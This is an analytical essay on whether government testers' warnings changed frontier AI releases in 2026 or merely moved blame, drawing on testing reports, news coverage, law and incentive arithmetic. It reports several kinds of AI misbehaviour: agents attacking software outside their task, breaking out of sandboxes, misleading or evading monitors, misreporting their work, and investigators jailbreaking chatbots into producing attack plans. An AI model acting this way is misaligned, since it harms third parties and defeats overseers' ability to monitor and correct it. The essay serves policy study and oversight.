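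A customer following the story could reasonably have blamed the model, its developer or the tester, and would have had little reason to cancel a contract if the tester was at fault. The clearest change afterwards was at UK AISI, which promised live monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

### Astra's behaviour in simulation

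UK AISI's next test of this kind posed no danger to outsiders because other language models simulated everything the tested model interacted with. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra this cybersecurity evaluation before OpenAI released the model. The testers switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

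Astra completed an attack on simulated software projects outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to test for this particular failure, so these rates don't estimate how often Astra would do this in real work. Signs of a simulation may also have changed Astra's behavior, which UK AISI called the main limitation of its results.

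Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, mentioned the disabled classifiers in the subheading. Constantin also reported that clearer instructions reduced the attacks, which matters to anyone deploying the model. When UK AISI repeated the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%).

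Someone who read only the headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) would probably conclude that instructions made no difference. The headline fits the 8% much better than the 29.2%, although the article reports the test conditions properly. A company could use the full finding, but not the headline alone, to write better instructions and restrict what its agents can reach.

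*GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, also reports the finding with its conditions. It then connects the finding to OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, on the grounds that safeguards might not be enough for future models. It cites no source for that connection, so it is poor evidence that UK AISI influenced the decision.

The headlines also came too late to affect Astra's own release. The analyst firm Futurum had mentioned the finding in its launch review, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, weeks before UK AISI's post of 28 September, but until the institute published under its own name, the finding was one item among many in the launch coverage. To influence a release through the press, a tester would have to publish before the launch, which its agreement with the developer may not allow.

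Testers can make distortion less likely by putting the main caveat where reporters will see it first. UK AISI wrote in the abstract of its December report on the two Astra models that its results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Help Net Security then gave the caveats their own section, which noted that the simulated network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' systems.

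### The claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a more dramatic claim about Anthropic's Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. Readers had no report to check the claim against.

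Later in June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which SecurityWeek carried under the title *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together as part of Project Glasswing. The model identified certain flaws within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

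By then the claim had changed as it spread. *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026), a summary of an Economist report for a news app, quoted Warner's "almost all" but dropped "almost" from its headline. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim, but described the systems as those the model was tested against, which could be far fewer than Warner's wording implies.

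| Account | Which systems | What Mythos did |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner | "Almost all" classified systems | Broke in within hours |
| IBTimes UK | Nearly all the classified systems in the test | Broke in within hours |
| Mishra's headline | All the NSA's classified systems | Broke in within hours |
| Official quoted by the Associated Press | Some highly sensitive systems | Found certain flaws within hours |

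An attacker who finds a flaw may still be unable to reach it, or another defence may stop the attack. The official's account is more precise than Warner's and probably closer to the truth, but it comes from one anonymous person. Rudd may also have told Warner more than the official was willing to tell a reporter.

Security specialists mostly doubted the dramatic accounts of Mythos rather than its ability. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advised organisations to strengthen their isolation and detection. The Next Web (2026) considered the underlying capability beyond dispute, whether or not the "more colourful account" was true. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking it to lift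 the June directive, so they had a reason to understate how unusual the models were.

Warner spoke the day before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. None of the reported reasons for the order involved classified systems, so the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected. CAISI could have corrected the record with a short technical statement if officials had not told it that month to stop publishing.

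### The GAO's covert tests

Congress has its own tester, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which the White House cannot silence in this way. On 18 November the GAO published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to find out how criminals or terrorists could misuse commercial AI.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators chose four widely used American platforms using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, and did not tell the developers.

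All four platforms at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and that every platform supplied usable attack information in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the results with experts, research and surveillance, and judged the plans largely viable despite some errors, such as one plan that put roads in the wrong place.

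Most of the information was not new. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes the GAO as explaining that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the tests do not show what a complete beginner could do.

Anthropic objected that the tests captured one moment and involved too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms, and the GAO agreed. If each platform had a 50% chance of failing such a test, all four would still fail about 6% of the time. Four failures out of four therefore suggest a fairly widespread weakness, but are almost no evidence of which platform is safest.

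The four developers did not really dispute the main result. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but said it could not verify the details. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Google pointed to the age of the models tested and that SpaceXAI promised to keep working on safety. OpenAI told the GAO that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers. Its spokesperson later said the company had made considerable improvements since the tests, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

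The complaint about age is partly fair. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by the time the GAO published. But newer models are not necessarily harder to trick, and the developers offered no comparable outside test showing that theirs were.

Customers could not use the report to choose a safer supplier, because the GAO did not disclose which platform had produced which plan, and all four had failed. A developer that fixed its own model would also gain no obvious advantage from the report, so the fix would prevent little of any loss.

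The same result is more useful to a legislator, because a rule for the whole industry looks more reasonable when all four chatbots fail than when only one does and its developer is the obvious one to fix it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes a video in which the GAO's Kevin Walsh called the findings evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

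### From a hearing to a law

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and she promised that one of its first hearings would examine AI risks. She also called for legislation and, according to Homeland Security Newswire, raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She does not appear to have taken a further public step by early December, but she did not yet control the committee's agenda.

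A hearing is usually an early step, and most hearings do not lead to a law.

| Step | What it can achieve | Who has to agree | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Answers the company chooses to give | One legislator | Days or weeks |
| Hearing | Public testimony, often voluntary | The committee chair | Weeks or months |
| Subpoena | Documents or testimony the company wants to withhold | The committee, under its own rules | Months if the company resists |
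| Funding | More testing, or a duty to publish results | Both chambers and usually the president | Up to a year |
| Statute | Binding duties on developers | Both chambers and usually the president | A year or more |

Legislators can send letters quickly, but recipients can easily deflect them. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Congress asked in August about CAISI's silence, but this did not get the unit to resume publishing.

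A committee could learn more by subpoenaing a developer's copy of what government testers had told it, even if the testing unit remained under instructions not to publish. The company might fight the subpoena in court or ask the committee to keep the documents confidential. But a developer that expects its correspondence to become public has a reason to fix a flaw before it is questioned about it.

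Congress could also use a spending law to increase CAISI's budget and require it to publish its findings. CAISI gets $10 million a year, so doubling that would barely change federal spending. The president would have to sign this law too, but he needs spending bills to keep the government running, so he has less freedom to reject them than a separate AI bill.

Democrats will control both chambers, but a bill normally needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump's June executive order kept pre-release testing voluntary, which suggests that he would resist a law making it compulsory. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

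They might find some, since the September letters came from both parties and two House committees had raised concerns about Chinese models in November. Legislators could attach testing requirements to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Trump vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. But the override concerned the whole defence budget, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of Congress would override him over AI testing alone.

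### What California's law adds

States can act without the president. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation.

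The law makes partly enforceable the promises that developers could previously abandon at will. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, so a developer would take a legal risk by calling a model safe after government testers had privately told it otherwise. The official warning might then be used as evidence in an enforcement case, whereas without the law it could only embarrass the company.

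SB 53 still leaves the release decision to the developer. A company can publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day, as long as it follows its own framework. The $1m penalty is also tiny next to the $500m that the developer in the earlier invented example gained by releasing a month early, and Anthropic takes in $1m in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

The law might not have covered the August incident either. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most incidents meet its definition only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents in UK AISI's test deceived outsiders and, as far as the institute could tell, hurt nobody.

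In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 could lose some of its force, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could replace them with a weaker national standard.

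### Changing plans before a law passes

The press can report a warning quickly enough to affect a release, but it can only pass the warning on to people who may not act on it. Legislators can compel a developer to act, but usually not in time. The GAO began its audit in December 2025, and the first hearing on its results will come in January 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI went from the GPT-5 series to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that. Legislators can therefore influence a particular release mainly if the developer changes its plans in anticipation of legislative action.

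There is some evidence that companies in other industries do this. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that toxic emissions had fallen faster in American states where environmental groups had more members. They used membership as a measure of how likely stricter rules were. Companies seemed to cut emissions partly to make those rules less likely.

A single AI developer has a weaker reason to delay a model to head off a new law. Suppose a warning raises the chance of a law from 10% to 15%, and the law would cost the developer $2bn. The warning's expected cost to the developer is $100m. But if delaying its own model for a month would lower the chance of the law by only half a percentage point, because its rivals' releases would still alarm legislators, the expected saving is $10m. The threat of a law is more likely to make developers agree on common safeguards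 or publish safety policies than to make one of them delay a release.

Developers have more reason to fix a flaw before launch when legislators single out one company. If a senator threatens before a launch to subpoena a developer's test results, that developer can avoid most of the embarrassment by fixing the flaw first. Hassan's planned hearing, however, covers AI risks in general, and legislators will find it harder to single out one developer because the GAO anonymised its detailed results.

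The prospect of legislation also puts little pressure on developers that welcome the law or help write it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the law largely required what the biggest developers had already promised to do. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Under that proposal, a voluntary testing agreement could have protected a developer from state rules even if the testers never published anything.

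A developer's support for regulation can still be sincere. A company that wants more time for safety work loses less by waiting if the law makes its rivals wait too. Anthropic's argument in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process is at least consistent with this. That position would be riskier for Anthropic than endorsing SB 53, because such a law could block one of its own releases.

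## Release decisions that changed in 2026, and where only blame moved

Developers delayed, restricted or cancelled several releases in 2026, although legislators rarely act quickly enough to affect a particular release. As far as the public record shows, no government body had published a warning about any of these models before the developer made its decision. Officials changed two of the decisions by other means, one with a binding order and the other with a private request.

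| Date in 2026 | Decision | Developer's stated reason | Official finding beforehand | Known outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations | Hackers could use it to break into networks | None published | None |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A binding order | None published | US government, after a report from Amazon |
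| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | A government request | Private concerns only | White House offices |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra late and restricts its cyber functions | A model this capable needed stronger safeguards | UK AISI's pre-release tests | None tied to the decision |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It strayed outside its instructions and reported its work poorly | UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra | None tied to the decision |
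| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations | Safeguards as robust as before | UK AISI's pre-release tests | None |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter access to its cyber functions | Its strongest safeguards yet | UK AISI's pre-release tests | None |

### Did a warning cause any of these decisions?

Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused the restriction. Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?* reports that Anthropic planned in June to give another 150 organisations access. Access grew after the assessment, although the new users were supposed to repair software before criminals could attack it.

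Anthropic switched the models off in June after a binding order, and the public had seen no official finding at that point. RANE (2026) links the order to White House concern about China's access to Mythos 5.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of an unenforceable request changing a release. OpenAI had briefed officials for about a month, and chief executive Sam Altman had visited the White House in early June. According to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*, the company was prepared for a staggered rollout but not for a cap of about 20 partners, each needing federal approval. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, writes that the national security concerns reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials apparently wanted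 intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*). It described compliance as the best way to reach more customers within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

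The request had some official basis in Trump's June executive order, which let developers volunteer a model for up to 30 days of federal review, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. But it came two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to fear that a refusal would bring a government order. UK AISI has no such power behind it, so it could not count on the same response.

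OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's own tests as the reason for caution with GPT-6 Astra. The tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's internal rules, this level of capability is Critical and requires stronger safeguards before release. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI initially offered advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access at all.

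UK AISI published its account of Astra's behaviour too late to affect the launch. But AISI's private findings may have influenced the safeguards, and OpenAI may have expected those findings to become public.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to an official finding stopping a release. OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). UK AISI had already found the same tendency to go out of scope in GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had also reported incidents in which its own test models reached outside platforms, so it might well have shelved GPT-6.1 without UK AISI's finding.

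A warning about one model might also lead the developer to improve the next one. UK AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had attacked real software projects during a test. When Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) puts the figure at 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may have worked on reducing this behavior because of UK AISI's report, but it had also reported incidents of its own. The 3.1% may be too low, because the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

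UK AISI tested both November releases before they came out. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the two Anthropic models differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals of cyber requests only to a smaller, separately approved group, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. UK AISI published its report on Astra two weeks after the model's release.

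### Fixes that leave no public trace

Government testers may have changed more than the table shows, because a developer that fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to mention who found it.

One of the few documented examples concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to it in July 2025 and tested it again after release. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account, in which outside testers found new vulnerabilities and helped the company fix them. OpenAI wrote that an attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session, and that CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and disclosed it publicly in September.

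That same month, Anthropic wrote that CAISI and UK AISI had tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models launched. One bypass they found led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching them. The public would probably never have heard about this if Anthropic had not written about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning during UK AISI's tests, with up to 80% missing in long simulated attacks. UK AISI warned that the same fault after launch could undermine attempts to monitor the model through those summaries. A developer could probably fix this without announcing it, and users would notice only that the summaries had become more reliable. UK AISI also did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra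 acting as an agent, so a developer in a hurry may get fewer findings to act on.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers, which have little reason to describe findings they ignored. It shows that private testing can lead to fixes, but not how often. A testing body could help by publishing, perhaps twice a year, how many flaws it reported before release and how many of those the developers fixed, without having to identify the flaws.

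### How far to trust the stated reasons

A developer's explanation for a decision is easier to believe if the developer gave something up and later acted consistently with that explanation. Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview meets both conditions fairly well. The company gave up general sales for two months, then released a version with safeguards against the danger it had named. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said that passing risky requests to an older model was "the core of why we have been able to release Fable", according to Financial Express.

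Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons. It was reportedly paying $1.25bn a month to lease a data centre from xAI, so it may not have had the computing capacity to serve everyone. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. None of this shows that the safety reason was false, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its own tests had found that model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. The two decisions may still have been consistent, because GPT-6.1 could have been much worse than either of the other models.

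OpenAI's position on monitoring raises a similar doubt. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum reported that OpenAI had said it would not tolerate a further decline in monitorability without new ways to verify the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. OpenAI released it with expanded monitoring, but it is unclear whether that counts as a new way to verify alignment, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

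OpenAI also had financial and competitive reasons not to delay GPT-6.2. It was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two days after the release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. These reasons don't prove that OpenAI rushed the release.

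A developer's safety statement can be accurate and still leave out the risk that prompts the government to act. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. A universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Three days later the government acted on a narrow bypass, which the statement had not ruled out.

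### Staff who think a model is unsafe

A developer's employees see test results before customers, investors or legislators do, and some of them take part in the release decision. Axios cited more than two dozen sources in its November report on staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared their companies' unreleased models. IBTimes UK reported that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors.

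Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under consideration was to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a fear that executives had become "out of touch" with the risks and would put profit first.

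An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The reported sources are a small and probably unrepresentative share of the two companies' thousands of employees, but some had presumably seen evidence that no one outside the companies had.

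Staff can refuse to work on a launch, resign, or take their concerns to the press. They can have a lot of power when they act together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They were not asking for slower releases, though, and employees who own shares may lose money if a launch is delayed.

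In the earlier invented example, suppose that releasing over staff objections adds a 5% chance that key researchers leave, delaying the next model by three months. At $500m a month, that delay would cost $1.5bn, so the expected loss is $75m. This is more than the $50m expected loss from investors, but far too little on its own to outweigh the $500m gain from releasing now. If the most worried researchers resign, the company also loses the people most likely to object next time.

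Managers could find it harder to dismiss these employees' concerns if government testers had given the same warning. Employees may also know about official findings that outsiders never see. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But there is no public sign that the people Axios spoke to were relying on a government finding.

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay six days after the Axios report. Staff may have argued for the delay, but the article probably did not cause it. Business Today reports that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen security, and this may have been the same delay.

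### Research on avoiding blame

A warning can also protect people from blame without making anyone safer. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. Weaver described eight strategies they use, including passing a difficult decision to someone else and finding a scapegoat.

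In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, who studies public administration, argues that people blame an organisation when they think it was responsible for an avoidable harm. He identifies three ways officials can escape blame: changing how they present events, changing who is formally responsible, and choosing policies and procedures that leave them less exposed, such as following fixed rules or leaving individuals to decide for themselves.

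An official warning makes later harm look more avoidable because it shows that someone foresaw the danger. It also gives the agency a dated record of the warning, which may be useful to the agency even if nobody acts on it.

### Three ways to pass on responsibility

After an attack, an agency could say that it had warned everyone. For example, if a company took a week to patch and then suffered a breach, officials could cite the NCSC's advice to patch within hours. No agency seems to have clearly said this in 2026, perhaps because no major attack has yet followed a warning about a named model.

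The advice is still useful, and giving it doesn't prove bad faith. UK AISI also published an unflattering account of its own August incident, which an institute concerned only with avoiding blame might have withheld. The incentive to avoid blame is more likely to affect how often an agency warns. An agency would probably draw more criticism for staying silent before a disaster than for a false alarm, so it has reason to warn too often.

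Developers cite outside testing and published risks as evidence of care. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that it would "be transparent about what risks remain" and that it believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. This disclosure gave customers a real warning and gave OpenAI a record it could use to show that it had hidden nothing.

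Government testing can make a launch seem more trustworthy than the results justify. According to the system card, UK AISI made no claim about how well monitors could oversee Astra overall. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it wrote that evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". A customer who reads only that UK AISI tested a model could easily assume the model passed.

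Finally, a developer can argue that users knew the risk and carried on. Under OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms, users agreed that they relied on its outputs at their "sole risk". OpenAI gave Astra users a more specific choice in some products. If a monitor pauses a task because the model may be doing something unauthorised, users can review the action and decide whether to resume. In the API, which other software uses to reach the model, the task stops instead.

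OpenAI doesn't present the user's decision to resume as an acceptance of liability, but after an accident it could point out that the user chose to continue. Users may have too little information to choose well, because privacy protections sometimes prevent OpenAI from explaining a pause in detail. Anyone the agent then attacks would have had no part in the decision.

### What warnings and contracts do to liability

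Contract terms mainly affect claims between a developer and its customers. A company that accepted a limit on OpenAI's liability may recover little if an agent deletes the company's data. Someone outside the contract whose network the agent damages never agreed to that limit, but would usually have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

An official finding can help the stranger do so by showing that the developer knew of the danger. The developer can respond with evidence of its tests and safeguards. American courts generally treat compliance with an official safety standard as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof. UK AISI's tests are weaker evidence because they do not set a standard that a model can meet.

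A manufacturer can reduce its liability by warning users of a danger they are able to avoid. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer generally cannot rely on a warning if it could reasonably have made the design safer. A warning that an agent may attack strangers would therefore be a poor defence for a developer that could have prevented the attacks cheaply. Courts have not yet settled how far product liability law applies to AI models.

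Cigarette makers got more protection from official warnings. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on cigarette labelling blocked some claims that manufacturers should have done more to warn smokers. A jury had earlier found Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer, 80% responsible for her own injuries. AI developers cannot expect the same protection, because no comparable federal law gives a UK AISI report that effect. But a jury could decide that a customer who ignored the report was partly at fault.

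The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will prevent manufacturers from using contract terms to escape liability to an injured person. But it protects individuals, mainly against injury and damage to private property or data, so a company whose network was breached could not rely on it.

### A test for telling pressure from blame shifting

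A government warning counts as pressure on the developer if it changes access to the model, the timing of its release or its safeguards. A warning that changes only who would answer for harm shifts blame without reducing the risk.

| Event in 2026 | Access, timing or safeguards | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | 13-day delay to the public release, about 20 partners at first | Little change |
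| Astra's monitor, September | The monitor can pause or stop a task | Users who resume a task may share responsibility |
| A developer mentions UK AISI's testing at a launch | The mention changes nothing | The developer has evidence of care |
| UK AISI's report on the Astra models, December | No known change by OpenAI | Attacked organisations can no longer say nobody warned them |

The GPT-5.6 request was pressure. Astra's monitor shows that a developer can reduce a risk while passing on some responsibility. UK AISI's December report might make people safer if organisations follow the NCSC's advice, even if OpenAI changes nothing. The test therefore shows whether a warning influenced the developer, but not whether the warning was useful.

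The test can be hard to apply even when a developer announces a change. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, which could mean fewer false alarms or weaker protection. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. An outside tester could check that claim by trying the same attacks on both versions.

A delay also does little good unless someone uses the time. There is no public account of what officials learned about GPT-5.6 in those 13 days. Even when there is a real improvement, a warning may not have caused it, so the dates and the developer's other reasons still matter.

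### Can blame make the next release safer?

Assigning responsibility can change a developer's later decisions even if it comes too late to affect the current release. A developer that has received a specific warning would struggle to claim ignorance if its next model caused the same harm. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI companies would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for damage, according to Tom's Hardware. He was arguing that fears about the models did not justify regulating them.

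Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $10bn of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $200m. If the victims have a 10% chance of recovering their losses, the developer expects to pay $20m. If an official warning raises that chance to 40%, the developer expects to pay $80m. The extra $60m would not justify delaying the release for a month if the delay would lose the developer $500m.

The warning could still justify a cheaper precaution. If a $30m safeguard halves the chance of harm, it saves the developer $10m before the warning and $40m after it, so the developer has a financial reason to add it only after the warning. At least in this example, legal responsibility is therefore more likely to improve safeguards than to delay releases.

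Victims may have trouble recovering any damages. An attacker may use several models, and investigators may never establish which one made the attack possible. A court case could also take years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times.

Using official findings against developers in court could also make them less willing to allow testing. Pre-deployment access is voluntary, so a developer that expects an unfavourable finding has a reason to refuse it. A tester could reduce this risk by giving the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing the finding, but this would delay publication.

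Dividing the blame also weakens deterrence. If a court split a $1bn loss equally among the developer, a user who resumed a paused task and a victim that was slow to patch, the developer would pay about $333m. It would then ignore two-thirds of the loss when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. The developer is usually the one who can most cheaply prevent a bypass of a model's safeguards. It may be the customer when an agent has permissions it doesn't need, or the victim when a patch has been available for months. A warning that lists what each of them can fix would make it harder for them to blame one another.
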